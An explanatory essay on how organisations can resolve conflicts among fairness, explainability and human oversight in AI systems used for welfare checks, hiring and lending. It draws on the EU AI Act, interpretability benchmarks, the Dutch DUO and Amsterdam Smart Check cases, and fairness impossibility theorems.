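# Resolving conflicts among fairness, transparency and human oversight in AI decisions

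## Why shared principles do not decide particular cases

Public agencies, employers and lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare operational decisions, meaning decisions about a person or case that arise in an organisation's daily work. A benefits office that receives more applications than its staff can investigate uses a model to pick out those most likely to contain errors or fraud. An employer with two thousand applicants for forty jobs uses software to rank the CVs, and recruiters read only the top of the list. A bank scores a loan application and refuses it because the score falls below a cut-off. These decisions are routine for the organisation, but they can leave a person without money for weeks, without a job interview or unable to buy a house.

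Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many sets of principles for AI systems. These largely agree that the systems should be fair and transparent, that people should oversee them, and that somebody should be accountable for the results. But the principles do not specify which of these requirements should take priority when a particular decision cannot satisfy them all.

### What the words mean

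Fairness can mean that similar people get similar treatment, or that groups get similar results. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) illustrates the first idea with two equally qualified employees of different genders, who should have similar chances of promotion, and the second with equal loan approval rates for women and men in the same financial situation. Although these examples are similar, a system can easily satisfy one idea without the other. Suppose an employer's software deducts points for every gap in a CV. It applies the same rule to everyone, but if more women than men have taken time out to raise children, women still get fewer interviews.

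EU law makes a related distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on a protected ground such as ethnic origin, whether or not anyone intended it. Indirect discrimination works through a criterion that looks neutral, and an organisation can justify it if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate. Computer scientists use fairness measures, which are statistics that compare how a system treats different groups, such as the share of each group that gets an interview.

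Transparency is openness about a system, and it matters whether that openness is toward the public, an overseer such as an auditor, or the person whose case is being decided. Explainability is narrower, and is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a particular output. A bank could publish its entire model without helping a refused applicant understand the decision. It could also tell her exactly which entry in her credit file led to the refusal, while nobody outside the bank learns that the model refuses twice as many creditworthy people in one district as in the next.

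Human oversight is people's power to monitor an AI system, override its outputs or stop it. In the benefits office, the overseer could be a caseworker who approves every flag before an investigation begins, a supervisor who watches the weekly totals and can switch the model off, or a reviewer who reopens a file after a complaint. Each catches different mistakes. The caseworker may notice an absurd flag but will not notice that most flags fall on one neighbourhood. The supervisor can see that pattern but not the absurd flag, and the reviewer sees only the cases people complain about.

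Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must justify a decision and answer for it. Oversight does not guarantee accountability. A caseworker with thirty seconds per file has the formal power to override the model, but it would be odd to hold that caseworker solely accountable for a cut-off that management chose.

### How they pull apart

Suppose the bank uses a scorecard with ten factors, and any clerk can say which of them led to a refusal. The scorecard wrongly refuses 30 of every 100 creditworthy applicants with short credit histories, many of them young people or recent immigrants, compared with 10 of every 100 other creditworthy applicants. A more complex model, which looks for patterns in bank-account data, wrongly refuses only 15 of every 100 creditworthy applicants with short histories. But nobody at the bank can say with any confidence why the model refused a given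 person, so fairness conflicts with explainability.

Transparency can make a benefits office's checks less effective. If the office publishes the signs that trigger a check, such as a declared income just under the legal limit, honest applicants can see what happens to their data and researchers can look for bias. But dishonest applicants also learn to avoid a check by declaring a little less.

Human oversight can conflict with consistent treatment when an employer lets recruiters override software that ranks job applicants. If one recruiter forgives a two-year gap in a CV and another does not, two applicants with the same record get different answers depending on who reviews them. Without overrides, applicants would be treated consistently, but the software's mistakes would go uncorrected. Experiments are needed to show whether overrides do more good than harm.

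### Why the principles leave the choice open

Shared principles do not decide particular cases partly because they are vague. Boufaied and colleagues cite an example from the software literature, a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background", and point out that developers could not tell how to measure or enforce it. The problem seems worse than that, because a literal reading would stop the bank from looking at income and debts, which a lender has to consider, while a loose reading would rule out almost nothing.

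More precise wording would help only so far, because these values come in degrees, and an organisation that becomes fairer or more transparent gives up some of something else. The bank's scorecard and its complex model are both "fair and explainable" to some extent, but the scorecard is easier to explain and the complex model is fairer. Adding another principle does not narrow the choice, because it gives the bank another way in which the two models differ.

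Ranking the principles would not solve this problem. If the bank decided that fairness always comes first, it would have to give up every explanation it offers if that would prevent a single wrongful refusal in a hundred thousand, and hardly anyone who puts fairness first has that in mind. People seem to want trade-offs that depend on how large the gain and the loss are and on who bears them, which no short list of principles specifies. European fundamental rights have the same structure. Meding describes them as neither absolute nor hierarchical nor quantifiable, so that courts and officials have to apply them case by case.

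The principles are still enough to rule out some options. A secret system that allows no appeal and treats a minority worse than an available alternative would fails all of them, and the bank can reject it without further theory. An organisation can also use the principles to decide what to measure. However, they do not determine which option to choose when each of those remaining is better in one respect and worse in another.

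Medical ethicists had this argument decades earlier. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medicine, none with fixed priority over the others: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. In 1990 Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that such principles serve as headings for things worth remembering, and that the doctor still has to decide by some other means. Defenders answered with methods for making principles more specific and for weighing those that still conflict.

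*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) found substantial overlap between existing sets of AI principles but, drawing on a comparison with bioethics, judged them often too broad to guide practice. It called for research into the tensions that appear when people try to apply the principles, and for processes to resolve them. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was more pessimistic in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, published the same year. Mittelstadt argued that medicine has a common aim in the patient's good, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can discipline a doctor. AI development had little of this, Mittelstadt argued, so agreement on principles could hide deep disagreement about what they meant. If Mittelstadt is right, the better procedures that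 Whittlestone and colleagues' diagnosis calls for will achieve little until somebody has the power to enforce them.

### What the EU AI Act demands, and when

The European Union's AI Act turns several of the principles into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 10, providers (the firms that develop a system) must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output. Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it in operation. This oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, according to *Article 14*, a summary from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

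The EU AI Act demands fairness, transparency and oversight together but contains no fairness measure. Meding points out that it does not define "bias", and its transparency article probably does not require anyone to use a fairness measure. Providers must document the metrics they use for potentially discriminatory impacts, but they can choose which metrics to use. Article 10 also concerns the data that go into a system, while most fairness measures compare the system's decisions. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), which proposes a standard for quantified fairness, likewise finds no specific metric or method in the law. Since some measures are mathematically incompatible, a provider can choose the one that makes its system look good, which Meding calls "fairness hacking".

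European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. Meding doubts that they can go far beyond the Act's own text, and warns that a standard could produce a false sense of safety. The standards are also late, and their lateness is one reason why most of the high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties on the ground that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, charts the new dates. For operational decisions the main ones are these:

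| Rule | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring by governments | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation of an individual decision (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper; practical effect uncertain |
| Bias checks, transparency to deployers and human oversight for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
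| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person whom a decision significantly affects may obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The article is not in the postponed part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether anyone, including the refused loan applicant, can use the right before December 2027.

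Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, explains that the duties in Article 50 have applied since August. They concern uses such as chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, and do little for someone whose file a model scores in the background. A private bank's loan model that is in service before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Kowalski also reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classed as high-risk. Ordinary discrimination law, which assesses justifications case by case, continues to apply.

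The legislators did settle one conflict. To test a system for ethnic bias, an organisation usually needs to know people's ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a in the European Union's amending law permits its use in exceptional cases, when no other data would be adequate, provided the data is kept under strict security and deleted afterwards. This is roughly how a rule settles a conflict, by stating which value gives way, in what circumstances and with what safeguards. The Act contains no comparable rule for the bank's two models.

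### What happens without a procedure

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people who build AI systems, for about 45 minutes each, about how they handled fairness in projects in 23 countries. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so that the study would not attract only people who already cared about it. Model performance, deadlines and missing features often took priority over fairness. At least fourteen of the 26 described no formal technique or protocol for promoting it. Many at first confused fairness with accuracy, and one said that a model with accuracy above 80 per cent was fair. But a model can be 80 per cent accurate overall if it is right about 95 per cent of the people in a group that makes up two thirds of applicants and only 50 per cent of everyone else.

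The sample is small and rather junior (twenty of the participants had five years' experience or less), and the data are people's own accounts of their work. The study cannot show how often fairness loses out, but it suggests that when this happens, usually nobody has decided that it should. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a much broader review of 161 empirical studies, supports this. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but practitioners still lacked training, organisational support and tools that fit their daily tasks. The review excludes studies that cover only public-sector developers, so it is weaker evidence about a benefits office than about a bank.

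When nobody resolves a conflict between principles, someone's choice still settles it in practice. An engineer sets a cut-off to meet a release deadline, and that cut-off then determines how many creditworthy people the bank turns away. This choice is open to two separate objections. The cut-off may be wrong because a better balance between the values was available, and the engineer may have lacked the authority to choose it even if it was right. Evidence and argument bear on the first objection, but better analysis does not answer the second. An analyst who has worked out the ideal trade-off for a benefits office does not thereby gain the authority to decide how many innocent families should face an investigation, and a minister who has that authority can still use it badly.

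Both complaints shape the order of the work. An organisation should first check that the conflict is real, since the bank may be able to build a simple model that is just as fair as the complex one. If fairness itself is in dispute, the organisation has to choose between measures that cannot all be satisfied at once. If it relies on human oversight, it needs evidence that oversight improves the decisions. It can then weigh what remains in conflict, by reasons or by numbers. If reasonable people still disagree, it can turn to deliberation among those with a stake or a mandate, or to the way it decided earlier cases. Whatever it decides, it owes the people affected reasons they can challenge and a way to reopen the decision if those reasons prove bad.

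## Checking that a conflict is real

An organisation can look for conflicts before a system goes live, while the design is still easy to change. It starts by identifying the people affected, who for the bank include creditworthy applicants with short credit histories, other applicants, the clerks who have to explain refusals and the auditor who looks for discrimination. The bank then writes down what each value requires for each of them, stating the requirements specifically enough that a system could fail to meet them. Fairness might require the bank to refuse creditworthy applicants with short histories no more often than other creditworthy applicants. Explainability might require that a clerk can name the entries that led to a refusal.

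The bank then asks, for each design choice, whether a change would help one value and harm another. These choices include which data and type of model to use, where to set the cut-off and who may override the result. Replacing the scorecard with the complex model would create a conflict, because it would reduce wrongful refusals but take away the clerks' explanation. Lowering the scorecard's cut-off would also reduce wrongful refusals and leave the explanations unchanged, although more loans would go to people who default. The conflict therefore comes from a particular design choice. Calling it "fairness versus explainability" is misleading because it suggests that every gain in one must reduce the other.

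*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) describes ten interactions among accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency, and can serve as a checklist for this search. Some of the interactions are conflicts, some are mutually helpful, and some depend on the circumstances. Transparency, for example, can expose an unfair system and create pressure to repair it, but it can also help people exploit the system. For cases like the benefits office's warning signs, Sanderson and colleagues suggest opening the system to a trusted auditor instead of the public. Somebody independent can then look for bias, which removes part of the conflict, but honest applicants still learn nothing.

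The catalogue leaves out accountability because that is hard to quantify, and human oversight is not among its six aspects, so an employer worried about inconsistent overrides would not find that problem in it. Its entries are also better treated as possible conflicts to investigate than as established findings. For example, it reports that fairness provisions never improve accuracy and typically reduce it, but *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) found hardly any loss in projects with government agencies in criminal justice, mental health, housing safety and education. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites work in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or by correcting for bias in the data they had.

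Even an imperfect checklist is useful if people would otherwise not look for conflicts. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), the sequel to the catalogue, notes that many designers and developers are unaware of these tensions.

### Four kinds of conflict

What an organisation should do about a conflict depends on its cause.

Some conflicts are logically unavoidable. The benefits office cannot publish its complete list of warning signs and also keep that list from applicants who intend to cheat. Certain fairness measures are similarly incompatible. More money or better engineers cannot resolve these conflicts, so the office has to soften or give up one of its demands.

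Other conflicts are unavoidable only with present methods. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables of data, so they can make predictions from a new table straight away. They predict very well, but nobody can follow how they reach a prediction. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last step of such a model with a weighted average of past cases, so a reviewer can see which cases influenced a prediction and by how much. Across 55 datasets, the modified model performed on par with existing ones. This reduces the conflict between accuracy and transparency but does not remove it, because the network still determines which past cases count as similar by a process that remains opaque. A bank that decided in 2023 that this conflict was unavoidable should check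 whether it still is.

A shortage of money or time can also cause a conflict. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found an "interpretability tax", meaning that methods that explicitly search for a small, simple model took significantly longer to train. Skilled staff are also scarce. When a bank says that it cannot have a model that is both fair and explainable, it may mean that it cannot have one by its deadline. That can be a good reason, but the bank should say so and state how long the delay would be, because someone with a larger budget might decide otherwise.

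A poor measure can make two goals appear to conflict when they don't. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) discusses healthcare systems that used patients' health spending as a proxy for their need for care. Spending was an especially unreliable sign of need for Black patients, partly because of injustice in access to care. If developers correct such a model so that equally sick patients get equal priority, it predicts spending less well, and fairness appears to reduce accuracy. But the hospital uses the model to judge need, and when accuracy is measured against actual need, the correction could make the model both fairer and more accurate.

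### Dropping options without weighing values

Once the options have scores, some of them may turn out not to involve a conflict at all. Suppose an employer has four systems for ranking applicants and has scored each from 0 to 1 on two values:

| System | Fairness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B is fairer than D and easier to explain. D is therefore a dominated option, meaning that another option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The employer can drop D without deciding how much fairness matters compared with explainability, since no view on that question would favour D over B. Neither A nor C dominates D, because each does worse than D on one value. Among A, B and C, a fairer option is always harder to explain. Economists call such a set the Pareto frontier, and choosing from it requires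 a judgement about values.

This test uses only the order of the scores, so it does not matter whether 0.8 is "twice as fair" as 0.4, or whether a tenth of a point of fairness is worth a tenth of a point of explainability. But the list of values must be complete. If D were the only system that let recruiters correct a wrong ranking, it would beat B on human oversight and come back into consideration. The scores must also be reliable. With a margin of error of 0.1 on each, B's lead over D could be due to measurement error.

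The employer should also ask whether systems other than these four are possible. If its engineers built a system E that scored 0.9 on both values, E would dominate every system in the table and end the conflict. The longest-running dispute in this field is mainly about whether a system like E usually exists.

### Does an explanation cost accuracy?

Many developers believe the most accurate models are too complex to understand. The bank's complex model is fairer to people with short credit histories because it makes fewer mistakes about them, so if these developers are right, the bank's problem is hard to avoid.

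In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. The argument mainly concerns structured data, which fits in a table with meaningful columns such as income or age. Rudin argued that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from being able to read the models, notice errors in the data and try again.

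Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 inputs. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and the number of past offences, had similar error rates on data from Broward County in Florida. The simple model may do better in practice, because clerks have fewer items to mistype. If they enter each of 130 items wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

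The evidence from lending is less favorable to Rudin. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the predicted property above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect model scores 1, and a point is 0.01. A gain of 3 to 5 points is large enough for a lender to notice.

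Since then interpretable models have improved. The explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each factor and for a few pairs of factors, then adds the results, so an analyst can plot each one's contribution. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models of this general type with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the explainable boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.8430, against 0.8439 for the best model built from decision trees and 0.8440 for a foundation model. It also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes.

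*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports similar results on 40 datasets, with a mean AUC of 0.9188 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.9174 for LightGBM, a leading opaque method. The explainable model's small lead comes from the artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM led by 0.9094 to 0.9080. The study's own models, which were more compact and presumably easier to understand, trailed the leading models by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Explainability may well reduce performance, then, but only when the explanation has to be short.

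The strongest recent evidence on the other side is *TabArena* (2025), which tested sixteen types of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. Its ratings imply that the top model, a neural network, would beat the explainable boosting machine about 83 per cent of the time, but they don't measure by how much. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4 per cent lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 30.6 per cent lower than a linear model's. For a model with an AUC of 0.92, a 14.4 per cent reduction in error would mean a gain of a little over one point. The comparison is also rather hard on the interpretable models, because it picks the best method for each dataset after the results are in. Even the top-rated model was 6.4 per cent behind on that measure.

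The performance gap between interpretable and opaque models varies by dataset, which averages can hide. *XNNTab* (2025) scored models on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression, the method behind many traditional scorecards, scored 0.701 against 0.716 for the opaque XGBoost. On another, it scored 0.476 against 0.942. But a single decision tree scored 0.844 on that second dataset and the study's own interpretable network scored 0.878, so most of the gap was due to logistic regression rather than interpretability.

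Rudin seems to be right that the trade-off is often small, but does not claim that it is always zero. The bank cannot look up the size of the trade-off for its own case, because Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of interpretable methods for yes-or-no predictions and could not tell from a dataset's general characteristics which method would do best on it. The bank has to build several interpretable models and compare them, particularly on applicants with short histories, since a model with a good average AUC can still wrongly refuse many people in a small group. It should also find out where the complex model's advantage comes from, since that model uses bank-account data that the scorecard lacks. If most of the gain comes from the data, the bank could add one or two readable factors to the scorecard, such as the number of months in which income exceeded spending, and keep its explanations.

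Checking that a conflict is real should also include testing the explanations. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes research on public-policy cases that found no direct trade-off, but also found that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. A model should therefore score high for explainability only if clerks and applicants can understand it, not just because it is of a type considered interpretable.

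### When the measures conflict and the values do not

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect some trade-off. The interpretable models a developer could build are a subset of all the models they could build, so the best interpretable model can't have a lower error on the test data than the best model overall. Requiring interpretability can therefore only reduce the best measured accuracy or leave it unchanged. The same holds for requiring a model to satisfy a fairness measure.

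Fazelpour accepts this but denies that it tells us much about values. The two minimums can be equal, or so close that the difference is negligible, because many different models often perform almost equally well. L may also measure the wrong thing, as the health-spending case shows. In many organisations, the model does not make the decision alone.

To illustrate the last point, Fazelpour adapts an example from earlier research in which the less accurate of two models works better with a human. Suppose half of a benefits office's files are routine and half are unusual. Model 1 has an error of 0.50 on both types. Model 2 has an error of 0.45 on routine files and 0.65 on unusual ones, for an average of 0.55. A caseworker has an error of 0.75 on routine files and 0.45 on unusual ones. If each file goes to whichever of the two handles that type better, the average error is 0.475 for the caseworker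 and Model 1, and 0.45 for the caseworker and Model 2.

This makes the strong assumption that somebody can sort the files correctly. But people do respond to a model's accuracy in ways that change the result. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a more accurate assistant put in less effort and made worse choices than recruiters with a less accurate one.

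Later effects matter too. A bank might equalise approval rates by lending to people who are unlikely to repay. Its fairness measure improves this year, but the defaults then damage those borrowers' credit records and make their next application harder. The bank appears to have traded accuracy for fairness, but the people the measure was supposed to protect are worse off.

Datta, Nissani and colleagues make this complaint more broadly in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022). They count more than 21 formal definitions of fairness and point to surveys in which members of the public rejected some of them. Measures of explainability have similar problems. Researchers have trained a model to discriminate in a way that two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, do not reveal. An employer could score such a system 0.9 for explainability even if its explanations misled everyone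 who read them.

These arguments show that a trade-off between two measures does not prove that two values conflict, but they do not show that the values agree. Fazelpour acknowledges this and expects a wider view to uncover new conflicts, for instance when more participation improves a decision but delays it. Suppose the bank replaces its poor measures, tests its models together with its clerks and follows borrowers for several years. If the complex model still refuses fewer creditworthy people and the clerks still cannot explain it, the bank has a real conflict that further criticism of the measures will not remove. Opponents of an explainability requirement can then fairly ask why anyone should suffer a wrongful refusal so that others can have an explanation.

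### What missing data can hide

A conflict can also be real without showing up in an organisation's figures. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. To help choose whom to investigate, DUO used a simple rule that gave higher risk scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents. The rule did not use ethnicity, and a clerk could have explained any score in a sentence. DUO scored more than 350,000 students with it, and its unequal effect on those with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

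DUO's rule was very easy to explain, but knowing how it worked did not reveal whom it affected. To find that out, DUO needed data on individual students' backgrounds, which it did not have. US lenders also lack such data on their applicants because, as Datta and colleagues note, US rules stop them from collecting demographic data in connection with a loan.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested a way round the problem on data from 2014 and 2019, covering more than 250,000 students. Their software starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the "high risk" labels vary most. It then checks, on data held back for the purpose, whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. For 2014 it found three clusters. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had supplied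 totals by migration background for each combination of education, age and distance, and from these the auditors estimated the make-up of each cluster:

| Typical students | Number | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational, close to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

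If the labels were spread evenly within each cluster, these figures would mean the rule labelled about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

The software contributed less to this finding than it might seem. It grouped students by the same three characteristics that the rule used, so its results were bound to show that students with high-scoring characteristics had high scores. The link to migration background came from the official totals. Without them, DUO would have had a reason to ask who was in the third cluster but could not have answered the question. Holstege and colleagues say the tool is a starting point for human experts and cannot establish unlawful discrimination.

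A second, more awkward gap in the data is that DUO knew whether the grant was justified for only the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed by hand. The auditors could compare how often the rule labelled each group, but not how often it did so wrongly across the whole population. This makes it harder to tell whether DUO faced a real conflict. If the three characteristics predicted misuse, equal treatment conflicted with efficient checking, and somebody had to choose between them. If they did not, checking students at random would have caught as many cheats and treated the groups more equally, so the rule was a dominated option. Checking a large enough random sample of students could show which was the case.

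### Inventing a conflict and denying one

An organisation may claim a conflict that isn't real to avoid an expense. For example, a supplier may say that an explainable model would be less accurate when it has never tried to build one. Rudin points out that suppliers have a motive for this, since it is hard to charge for each prediction from a model that consists of three rules anybody can copy. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The bank could write this requirement into its contracts now. It would still need to check that the supplier made a serious attempt, because a badly built simple model can make a complex one look necessary.

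The opposite error is to deny a conflict in order to avoid a choice. The bank would make this error if it adopted the complex model, added software that produces a plausible reason for each refusal, and announced that its lending was now both fair and explainable. Such software only approximates the model. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, as in an example of Rudin's, one applicant in ten gets an explanation that does not match the decision, and nobody can tell which applicants those are.

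People can also overlook a real conflict by looking only at averages. Suppose people with short credit histories make up a tenth of the bank's creditworthy applicants. The scorecard wrongly refuses 30 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else, or 12 per cent overall. The complex model wrongly refuses 15 per cent of those with short histories and, if it changes nothing for the others, 10.5 per cent overall. A manager who sees only the totals could reasonably call a difference of 1.5 points negligible and keep the scorecard, without learning that it wrongly refuses people with short histories twice as often as the complex model would.

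## Choosing between incompatible measures of fairness

A manager who compares groups instead of totals still has to choose a fairness measure, because the same model can look biased against a group on one measure and in its favour on another. Amsterdam ran into this problem when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on real results.

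### What Smart Check did

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. An investigation can delay money the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases.

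Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model that did well in the comparisons above. It calculated a score from 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned to predict which applications city staff would judge "investigation-worthy". That category was broader than fraud, since a serious mistake on the form could count, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

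Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the newsroom's account of its audit, gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
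| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people ÷ people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people ÷ flagged people | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in every row of the table except the last. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 44 per cent of those who were non-Dutch and 26 per cent of those who were Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong more often about those who were Dutch. Either group could therefore have used the table to argue that the model was unfair to them.

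### Why the measures disagree

The disagreement comes from a simple relationship between the measures. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of its applications that deserve investigation, and let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of those that the model catches. Correctly flagged people then make up p × TPR of the group. For each of them there are FDR/(1−FDR) wrongly flagged people, where FDR is the false discovery rate, so wrongly flagged people make up p × TPR × FDR/(1−FDR) of the group. Dividing this by 1−p, the share of the group with nothing to investigate, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

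FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [FDR/(1−FDR)] × TPR

Amsterdam's table contains enough information to check this. The model wrongly flagged 13.70 per cent of all Dutch applicants, which was 25.86 per cent of those with nothing to investigate. Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were therefore 13.70/25.86, or 53 per cent, of the Dutch total, so the base rate was about 47 per cent. The model correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88 per cent of Dutch applicants, or about 44 per cent of those it should have flagged (the TPR). The same steps give a base rate of about 60 per cent and a TPR of about 59 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Putting these into the formula gives 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26 per cent, for Dutch applicants, and 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44 per cent, for non-Dutch applicants. The formula follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any model, so the match shows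 only that the published figures are consistent with one another.

If the city had made the false discovery rate and the TPR equal for both groups, only p/(1−p) in the formula could still differ. It is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants, so the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have to be 1.67 times the Dutch rate.

The same arithmetic explains a public dispute over COMPAS, the risk score for US defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* how both could be right. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51 per cent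 of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ and a model wrongly flags at least some people, groups with equal false discovery rates cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. Such a score is calibrated if, in each group, 30 per cent of the people who score 30 per cent have the property being predicted, and so on for every other score. Kleinberg and colleagues also required the two groups to have equal average scores among people who have the property, and equal average scores among people who lack it. A score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. The proof does not depend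 on how the score is produced, so the limit applies to a caseworker's probability estimates as well as a model's.

### Improving several measures at once

Lighthouse Reports compares the situation to "a game of whack a mole", in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. This goes too far. The theorems exclude full equality on certain combinations of measures, but a model that is far from equal on all of them can still improve on all of them. Suppose Amsterdam had a better model, which flagged 40 per cent of each group and was wrong about a quarter of the people it flagged. With base rates of 47 and 60 per cent, the results would be:

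| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap (points) | Gap in first Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 40% | 40% | 0 | 18.5 |
| False positive share | 10% | 10% | 0 | 4.0 |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 25% | 0 | 6.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.9% | 25% | 6.1 | 18.0 |
| True cases caught (TPR) | 63.8% | 50% | 13.8 | 14.8 |

Every gap is smaller than before, and three have disappeared. The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so if any two of these are equal across groups, the third is too. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) likewise points out that equal shares flagged and equal false discovery rates can coexist when base rates differ. As long as base rates differ, the city cannot equalize both the false positive share and the false positive rate unless it wrongly flags nobody.

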